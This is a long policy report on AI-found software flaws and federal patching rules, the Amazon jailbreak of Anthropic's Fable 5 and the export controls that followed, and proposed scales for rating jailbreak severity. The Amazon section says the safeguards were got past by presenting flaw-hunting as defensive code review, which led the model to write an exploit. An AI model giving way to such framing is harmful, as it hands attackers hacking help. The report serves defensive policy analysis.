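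These percentages are rough because Anthropic has changed how it treats duplicates and some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory. Many reports are also recent, and their maintainers may need more time. But even if the true number of fixes were three times higher, more than 4,000 reported flaws would remain unfixed.

Companies with paid security teams seem to be coping better. Anthropic, which was promoting its own model, reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. But in June, VulnCheck said that vendors' security response teams and open-source developers had both told it that reports were overwhelming them.

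### Patching by risk

Organizations that can't install every patch at once need to decide which to install first. On June 10, eight days after the executive order, CISA issued BOD 26-04, a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and allows them to put off lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026).

An agency has to ask four questions about each flaw, according to Executive Gov. Can outsiders reach the affected system over the internet? Is the flaw in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws? Can an attacker fully automate the attack? How much control would the attacker gain?

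Suppose an agency uses the hypothetical library on a public website where citizens upload documents and on a test machine with no outside connection. If attackers are already using the flaw and can automate the attack, fixing the website is urgent because anyone can upload a malicious file. The test machine can wait because outsiders can't reach it.

The directive replaced BOD 19-02, which covered systems exposed to the internet, and BOD 22-01, which created the catalog of exploited flaws in 2021. The catalog still exists, but it is now one of four factors.

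BOD 26-04 binds federal civilian agencies. It doesn't apply directly to contractors, but CISA told agencies to review their contracts with companies that support or run their systems, according to Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). It also affects cloud providers indirectly, because FedRAMP (2026) requires them to adopt matching rules on detecting and reporting flaws by December 7, 2026. The directive is voluntary for everyone else, though CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, strongly encouraged the agency's other partners to adopt similar policies.

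At the Black Hat security conference in August, Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization". In September, CISA stopped issuing weekly roundups of new flaws, as Geller (2026) reported in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*. A weekly list is not much use when it runs to thousands of entries.

Moussouris argues that two and possibly three of the directive's four factors for ranking flaws by risk depend on the organization, so a single patching order from a central clearinghouse won't always be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. Whether attackers are using a flaw is the same for everyone, and a clearinghouse can usefully report it. But only the hospital knows whether the flawed software library runs on its public website or on a machine in a locked room. As a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle could therefore supply facts, but each organization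 would have to do its own ranking.

### Doubts about Gold Eagle

Most of the detailed criticism comes from security specialists who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch. Some run or advise private companies that do similar work, but they also know from experience how disclosure programs fail.

Gold Eagle can only coordinate the organizations that join it. Moussouris said security researchers around the world will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, doubted that anyone would see the clearinghouse as the first place to report a flaw, but he thought people would use it for flaws that need national coordination. Moussouris saw a smaller, more realistic benefit in stopping government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Agencies such as CISA have been scanning government code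 with Mythos, so this could save effort even if no company joined.

Companies have their own reasons not to take part. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that regulators or plaintiffs might use a bank's flaw reports against it. Flaws with no fix yet most need coordination, but Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies might be especially reluctant to report them.

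Staffing may be a more serious problem. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts to run a program of this size. Without more analysts, reports could go unread for weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, said VINCE would use automation and AI to analyze and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC. CISA presents Gold Eagle as a way to handle more reports than VINCE could alone.

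Automation should help sort reports, and Lorenc thinks worries about false ones are already "a bit outdated" because organizations have become better at using models like Mythos. Anthropic's 94% confirmation rate supports his view. But after a report is confirmed, people still do most of the work of persuading the vendor to act, settling a publication date and checking the patch. Gold Eagle could make the backlog worse if it sends valid reports to maintainers faster than they can fix the flaws.

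Section 2(e) of the order won't help much with that. It directs the White House budget office to look for grant money for developing AI that detects flaws, but the Federal Register text contains no similar provision for the people who repair them. Moussouris suggests funding open-source maintainers directly and making companies that profit from open-source libraries help pay for their upkeep.

A large store of unpatched flaws would also attract attackers. Moussouris asks why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". At the launch, the White House said it was designing its distribution system to avoid leaks, but it published no details. K&L Gates points out that the Software Engineering Institute is a federally funded research center, which must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies.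 These restrictions should reassure a company that worries about a rival seeing its data, but they don't make the computers harder to break into.

Government networks are vulnerable too. In November, hackers broke into Treasury's financial crimes bureau, which took systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Treasury’s financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack*). Treasury also runs Gold Eagle, though no public evidence connects the breach to it.

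The risk predates Gold Eagle. Anthropic already holds tens of thousands of candidate flaws, and other organizations that scan widely must have their own collections. A government clearinghouse adds another target, perhaps one more valuable to attackers, because its staff will have removed the false reports and marked the most dangerous flaws. The clearinghouse could reduce the risk by keeping technical details only as long as staff need them for a case, and by storing the most sensitive cases separately.

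Some critics think the program is unnecessary. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was "doing a great job." He said the government should instead rebuild CISA, which Congress had already given this role. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy official at the Department of Homeland Security, also questioned why the government didn't put more resources into existing structures.

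Three private efforts had started within about a month of Gold Eagle's launch. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, created Akrites to coordinate disclosure. Chainguard's Athena organizes findings, and IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle partly overlaps with all three, and that another new organization may not reduce duplication, if that was the aim.

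CISA says Gold Eagle supplements the private sector's work and doesn't replace it. But a maintainer might receive reports of the same flaw from Anthropic, Akrites and the government, each with a different deadline. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, still hopes the programs can work together. He expects there will be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" for every flaw, but nobody has published one that covers all the programs.

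Lorenc and Moussouris both see a useful role for Gold Eagle if it stays modest. Lorenc thinks the government should tell people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Federal agencies often know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, while a private clearinghouse may not. The agencies could use that knowledge to tell maintainers which flaws to patch first, and they could suggest other ways to reduce the risk when operators can't patch custom-built industrial equipment. Moussouris says a clearinghouse that checks findings, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". She advises building capacity deliberately, because no single organization can handle all critical infrastructure software and every important open-source package.

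## Amazon's report on Fable 5 and the export controls of June 2026

There is an established way to report software flaws to the people who can fix them, but Amazon had none for the jailbreak its researchers found in Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it by phone, and about a day later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is the main known case of a cloud provider's finding about a model reaching the government, although much of the account comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

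| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing partners |
| June 11 | Amazon's chief executive tells senior officials about the jailbreak |
| June 12 | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them off for everyone |
| June 26 | Commerce lets a list of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
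| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide on its own services |

### How the finding reached the government

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how Amazon's finding reached the government. It reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak during a scheduled call with White House officials about another matter. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent directly, and he did so the same day. Two people familiar with Amazon described these calls. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs.

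By this account, Amazon told Anthropic first, but nobody has said publicly how much earlier. If Amazon began testing after the June 9 launch, Anthropic had at most two days' warning. Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune, three days before Herrera and Nolan, that it was still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic.

It's also unclear who started the conversation with the government. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). That doesn't fit easily with a remark on an unrelated call, though both could be true if officials had earlier asked cloud providers what they thought of the new model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, wrote that Amazon might have run the tests at the White House's request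 or on its own initiative.

At least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, although GeekWire later counted Amazon as one of the five. Neither outlet named the others. The officials had good reason for alarm if these companies had found ways around the safeguards independently, but the calls added very little evidence if the companies were passing on what they had heard about Amazon's report.

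There is no public evidence that CISA received Amazon's report or had a say in the response. Cai and Haslett name officials from the White House, Treasury and Commerce, and a White House official told them that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the participants in the later technical talks, and Anthropic has listed the agencies it worked with that spring, but neither list includes CISA. Officials may have consulted the agency without reporters hearing of it.

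### A day of phone calls

Some officials were already uneasy about Anthropic before Jassy called. Citing The Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company the administration suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. SK Telecom, which other news reports named as the firm, said there was no basis for linking it to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so Jassy's call probably set off a decision that part of the government already wanted.

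Semafor reported another possible reason, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. According to Nolan, the outlet could not say what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to discuss the model. Officials told Politico that they then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and heard that he was at a wellness retreat. Anthropic called this "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for Amodei around noon, that Anthropic offered other senior leaders while they waited, and that he was on the phone within 75 minutes.

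The administration and Anthropic also disagree about how much warning the company got. One official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

Amodei then spoke with senior officials in three calls, according to Cai and Haslett. He argued that the bypass was narrow and far less dangerous than a jailbreak that switched off all the safeguards, but he did not persuade Bessent and Cairncross. The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

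The order's text restricted only foreign nationals. A US official told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick to say the order effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official is right, the government intended the order to cut off Americans' access too.

### What Amazon's researchers got from the model

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards by presenting the search for flaws as ordinary defensive work on code. In its June 30 account, Anthropic said the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

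Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, the disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security, before the government issued its order. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. She told the Washington Examiner (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026) that the report discussed no new flaws in real software. People also had to help turn the model's output into working tests.

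Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, gave The Wall Street Journal a similar assessment. GeekWire quotes him as saying that Fable had found bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information".

Anthropic then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open model, all found the same flaws as Fable 5. Anthropic tried eight models on the single exploit, and all of them could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model that nobody had proposed restricting.

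These results are good evidence that an attacker would have gained almost nothing from the specific output in Amazon's report. They are weaker evidence about the technique, because the known or planted flaws may have been easy enough for both a strong model and an average one to find. The model underlying Fable 5 is much better than Haiku at finding flaws that nobody has noticed, so an attacker might have learned more by using the same approach on unexamined code. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but its published comparison covers only the tasks in the report. The US official who spoke to Axios said the government had run its own tests, but didn't describe the results.

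Anthropic's later actions suggest that it really did consider this kind of work low-risk. Less than three months after the order, Fable 5.1 let every user search source code for flaws, which is close to the behavior that prompted the order.

### The case for the order

The officials' best argument starts with Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said for two months that models of this class were too dangerous for the public. It then released one with assurances about its safeguards, and within two days a company that knew the technology well had found a way past them. The NSA looked at the finding, and a White House official said the administration felt it had "proof". Nobody could be sure within a few hours how broadly the technique would work. On this view, a short pause would have been worth some lost revenue for Anthropic, because a serious failure could have given criminals a powerful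 hacking tool.

White House adviser David Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had reported the jailbreak, and that officials asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but he refused. Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly", according to a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" in handling the release, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

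Sacks, who was not on the calls he described, presented his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, according to Tom's Hardware. He also denied any connection with the earlier dispute over the Pentagon's supply chain risk label.

The officials' argument justifies asking for a pause, and perhaps insisting on one, but it doesn't explain why Lutnick's order also covered Mythos 5. Approved users of Mythos 5 already had most of the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable's safeguards gave them nothing new. The government's earlier worries about who was on the Glasswing list would better explain the wider order, but Lutnick gave Anthropic no written reason.

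### The case against it

Anthropic responded the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had also notified the government of the release date several times and heard no objection.

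Anthropic's most persuasive argument is that every lab's safeguards have some narrow weaknesses, so if one such weakness justified a recall, the same standard would prevent every lab from releasing a frontier model. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted Congress to set up a transparent process based on technical facts.

Anthropic was partly responsible for its own problem, however. Its classifiers deliberately blocked some requests that were probably harmless, so that a small failure wouldn't expose anything dangerous. This safety margin makes sense, but it meant that Anthropic had in effect labeled certain requests off limits and then told officials not to worry when one got through. Officials with a few hours to decide could easily have missed the difference between requests blocked as a precaution and requests that were dangerous.

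Moussouris went further than Anthropic and didn't think the behavior was a bypass. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and test the repair, and she considered a model that can't help with that much less useful to them. She predicted that any attempt to block the behavior would weaken the model for defense.

Moussouris had dealt with overly broad export rules before. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among dozens of countries on exports of arms and related technology, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly they also covered reporting security flaws and responding to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders.

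Anthropic picked her as a reviewer, so she was not a neutral appointee, but her description of the report's contents is specific and nobody has publicly contradicted it. Her selection may have made matters worse in Washington. Kahn recounts an Axios report in which an unnamed source said the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". That complaint did not address her reading of Amazon's report.

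On June 14, security professionals led by Alex Stamos of Corridor sent Lutnick and Cairncross the open letter calling for an end to the controls. It had 126 signers when SC Media reported on it, including at least 26 current or former heads of security, a founder of Google's open-source fuzzing project, and a former chief responsible AI officer at NSA. The group argued that secure code review is not an offensive ability and that defenders could already get it from weaker models, including Chinese ones. They asked for rules based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with restrictions kept to a minimum.

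Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had signed the letter without reading Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore better evidence of how defenders use these models than of what Amazon found. Zack Korman, cofounder of the AI security startup Embroidery, said the letter's statements contradicted each other, and there is some tension between calling the models "not uniquely good" and saying that defenders badly need them back. Korman added that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway. Another security veteran, Davi Ottenheimer, accused some signers of playing down abilities they had earlier described as a threat.

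### Amazon's conflicting roles

Amazon has said almost nothing about its part. Its spokesperson told several outlets that governments often seek a large cloud provider's advice on "potential security risks", and that the company doesn't share the details of such discussions. This neither confirms nor denies the reported calls, but it is consistent with the claim that officials asked first. Keeping such discussions private is defensible as a general policy, because few people would keep listening to a company that publicized every confidential warning.

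But Amazon had several interests in the outcome. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to add up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Anthropic had committed to spending $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). Amazon sells Claude to its own cloud customers and was one of the first Glasswing partners. It also develops models that compete with Claude and supplies cloud services to many of the agencies whose leaders Jassy was calling.

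Most of this money gave Amazon a reason to keep quiet. A shutdown would reduce the value of its investment and take a popular product away from its customers, as happened, so it is hard to believe that Jassy simply wanted to damage a rival. But as a government supplier, Amazon also had a reason to speak up, since agencies might never forgive a contractor that hid a serious weakness to protect an investment. Jassy's comment that all frontier models worried him could have been sincere, but it also extended the concern to labs in which Amazon had less at stake.

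It is unknown whether Jassy expected export controls. Herrera and Nolan think he almost certainly knew about the tension between Anthropic and the administration. An Amazon engineer told them employees were joking that their company had "snitched".

The Next Web warns that if a cloud provider can set off government action against a lab by calling a cabinet secretary, companies could use such calls against competitors. A provider could reduce suspicion of this motive by giving the lab and the government the same written report at the same time and stating its financial interests on the first page. Anthropic would then at least have known what it had to answer. Anthropic says that in June it had to work out which report the government was relying on.

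### The law behind the order

Commerce controls exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this through published rules and lists of controlled items. It can also privately notify one company, through an "is informed" letter, that a certain kind of transaction now needs a license. Just Security notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

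Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A violation could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The threat of penalties helps explain why Anthropic complied the same night and left the legal arguments for later. The licensing disclaimer in Executive Order 14409 did not protect the company.

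The letter relied on two provisions, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. One is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals from every country, and he didn't explain what military-intelligence use he had in mind. The other provision lets the government put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

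The order covered foreigners inside the United States through the concept of a "deemed export". If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to a French engineer in San Francisco would therefore count as an export to France. The regulations don't treat lawful US residents as foreign persons for this purpose.

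The legal dispute is mainly about whether answering a prompt "releases" the technology. A user gets text back but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The bureau has said that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. On that reading, Commerce could stop Anthropic from giving the weights to a foreign employee, but not from letting a foreign customer ask Fable a question.

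Commerce could reply that users can copy a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, they train another model on the original model's answers to huge numbers of questions, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese labs do this. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct a program's source code, with difficulty, from its machine-readable version, yet the rules on deemed exports expressly exclude that version. Commerce would also have to deal with an exemption for widely distributed software and with First Amendment claims.

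An export control written specifically for AI models might have been easier to defend. The Biden administration had created a category for model weights, but in May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the rule that contained it.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a research institute, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process in the 2018 act, and whether it had tested other models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court with little reason to decide whether the order was legal.

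### Who lost access

Anthropic already barred users in China, so the order mostly affected people the United States had no obvious reason to fear. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that they included security teams in partner countries. British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Politicians in several countries saw the shutdown as a reason to build their own models.

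Foreign staff at American companies, including Anthropic, also lost access. Many of Anthropic's employees are foreign-born, and Axios reported that they need the models for their work. The order may have blocked some of the engineers best able to repair the model's safeguards from accessing it.

The nationality rule was almost impossible to apply to cloud customers because other companies stood between the lab and the user. A cloud provider's customer might be a firm with thousands of employees in many countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they now needed internal controls on the nationality of people using AI. An agency or contractor that records its staff's nationality could perhaps have kept access under a narrower arrangement, but Anthropic had only hours to comply.

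### How Anthropic got the models back

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14. They wanted to show that they had already solved the problem, a US official told Axios, but CAISI and NSA said the changes weren't good enough. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. Tom Brown, an Anthropic cofounder with a technical background, took a larger role as discussions turned to how the model behaved under stress.

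On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations on a list attached to his letter. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he had considered "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach people who shouldn't have it, and found the safeguards adequate.

News reports differed on who was on the list. NPR's *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic’s most advanced AI model* described a small number of American companies and their foreign staff. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) included government agencies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic spoke of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and that the letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5.

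Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, therefore became available again first. This order made sense because Commerce could name the organizations using it, while Fable 5 depended on safeguards that the agencies were still testing.

To make Fable 5 available again, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to the company, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* gives the block rate as 99.9%, which is more than Anthropic claimed.

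Moussouris had said the behavior couldn't "meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defenders. If she meant that no filter could catch it, she was wrong, but she was right that filtering would produce false alarms. Within days of the relaunch, users complained that coding tasks and basic biology questions were being blocked, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

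Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, given on the day it announced its product's return, and it is hard to reconcile with the US official's statement that CAISI had rejected the first fixes. CAISI may have thought the safeguards were strong overall and still wanted this gap closed. If so, the agency that knew most about the safeguards may have been less alarmed than the officials who ordered the shutdown.

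Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reported that Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30 and that both sides confirmed it. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day and to AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry soon afterwards, so cloud customers, including agencies, waited longer than people who bought directly from Anthropic. Some foreign Glasswing partners waited even longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still working with the government to restore their access.

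As part of the withdrawal, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and deal with them, according to a DW report citing the letter, which Reuters had seen. The law firm Spencer Fane called the outcome a truce in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce withdrew these controls without giving up its claim that it had the power to impose them.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Companies can plan for strict rules more easily than for a government phone call on a Friday afternoon. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that labs might become less open with the government about their models. A lab that expects a minor jailbreak to lead to a recall has less reason to report it. Since June, however,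 labs also know that a cloud provider may report it anyway.

The immediate effect was more openness with the government. By early July OpenAI was holding back GPT-5.6 and talking to officials every day about its release, according to Axios, even though it could not see what Anthropic and the White House were discussing.

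## Rating and reporting jailbreaks

In June 2026, Anthropic and the government had about a day to judge how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, without a common scale. Anthropic has since drafted a scale with several other companies, and an industry body proposed a similar one in November. Reporting has improved less. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can easily report it to some labs but hardly at all to others, and it's unclear which government office, if any, would accept the report.

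### Why the rules for software flaws don't fit

A lab can't patch a jailbreak as completely as a software maker patches a flaw, because models and their classifiers learn from examples which requests to refuse. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains that better examples make decisions about when to refuse more accurate, but no model gets every case right. A lab that blocks one technique can therefore still miss a variation on it.

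The advantage has also shifted between labs and attackers. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours had produced no universal jailbreak of one of its defenses. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The institute also jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended the technique to longer tasks within days. Anthropic still said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, so it presumably considered this one too narrow to count as universal.

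Labs have an advantage over software makers because they can add a new filter on the servers that run the model, without customers having to install anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. This is compatible with CNAS's view, since blocking a known technique is much easier than preventing the next one. But there is no obvious date for publishing the details of a jailbreak. Someone who reports a software flaw can wait for the patch, whereas the details of a blocked jailbreak might still help an attacker build a version that works.

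The harm from a jailbreak also depends on what attackers can already do without it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, the 2021 flaw in the logging tool Log4j. In its example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious because no other tool could find it then. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would not help an attacker.

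A single technique may also work on models from several labs. Research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four frontier models tested by combining simple, public techniques. Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, has also compared how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably. Its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes frontier AI in its title as "only as safe as its weakest model". If one lab blocks a technique and another doesn't, an attacker can switch to the unprotected model. Flaws in shared software libraries create a similar problem, but CERT/CC has decades of experience warning many vendors at once.

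### Anthropic's severity scale

Anthropic outlined its scale for rating jailbreaks on June 30 and said it was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The companies modeled it on CVSS, the scoring system for software flaws, according to Resilient Cyber. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that the companies also wanted a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

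Anthropic published a fuller draft soon after Fable 5 returned. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so a jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon would need a different scale.

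| Criterion | What it measures | What lowers the score | What raises it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools do the same, or an expert has to pick out the useful answers | Expert-level output that could cause severe harm |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on only one flaw | It works on many |
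| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | The user must be very skilled with language models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that gives an expert hacker valuable help but takes great skill with prompts to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

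A lab adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the lab rates the finding CJS-0. Otherwise, the lab can raise the provisional level but not lower it. It might raise the level if the model has revealed a severe new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with others. Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether to raise the level, which could matter a lot if a lab and an agency disagree.

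The rule on capability gain has another weakness. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with "publicly deployed resources" that attackers can already use. If these include a rival's poorly protected model, a jailbreak of a well-protected model could score zero because the rival's model would have given the same help. The score fairly measures what the jailbreak adds, but a low score doesn't prove that the jailbroken model's safeguards work.

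CNAS had proposed its own four criteria on June 26. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth is depth, meaning whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task the model carries out by itself. Depth is a useful addition because a real attack usually takes many steps. Anthropic considers depth only indirectly, under breadth.

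*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which large AI companies work together on safety, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The system grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, and closely resembles Anthropic's draft. It's unclear whether the Forum dropped the draft's discoverability criterion or made it part of another.

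The Forum's backing could spread the idea, because its members include OpenAI and Meta, which Anthropic had not named as partners in its draft. But the system was still a proposal in November, and there is little public evidence that by early December any lab had formally adopted either version or any agency had agreed to use one.

### Scoring Amazon's finding

The author assigned the scores below, using words because the evidence is too limited for exact numbers. The last two columns are the author's guesses, based on public statements and news reports, at how each side would have scored the jailbreak in June.

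| Criterion | Author's score | Anthropic's likely score | Government's likely score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero for the reported output, unknown for the technique | Zero | High |
| Breadth | Low | Low | Medium |
| Ease of weaponization | Low | Low | Medium |
| Discoverability | Medium | Zero | High |

Capability gain determines the rating. The flaws in Amazon's report were already known or planted, and other models could match the reported output, so the finding rates CJS-0, the lowest level on the scale. The government shut down two models over this jailbreak.

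Officials could reply that they were worried about the technique, not the sample of output in Amazon's report. Anthropic's list of high-risk uses it wants to block includes finding flaws that other widely available models miss. If the technique unlocked that ability, its capability gain would be well above zero. Testers could check this by using the technique to search code with unpublished flaws that other models had failed to find. Anthropic's published comparison doesn't include such a test.

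The jailbreak's breadth score is above zero because, by one reviewer's count, the model found bugs in at least four programs. The score is low because almost all the output came from one kind of task. Officials might have scored breadth higher, since a technique that works on four programs may well work on many more.

People had to help turn the output into working tests, so ease of weaponization stays low. But the model wrote one exploit, and a cautious official could give that more weight.

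Apart from capability gain, the two sides would probably differ most on discoverability. Anthropic's rule gives a score of zero to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, as Amazon did. But the researchers may have found the jailbreak within two days of the launch, and Amazon's confidentiality wouldn't stop someone else from finding it just as quickly, so medium seems more realistic. Officials were also hearing from at least five other companies and reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had used the jailbreak. If that suspicion was correct, a high score would be justified.

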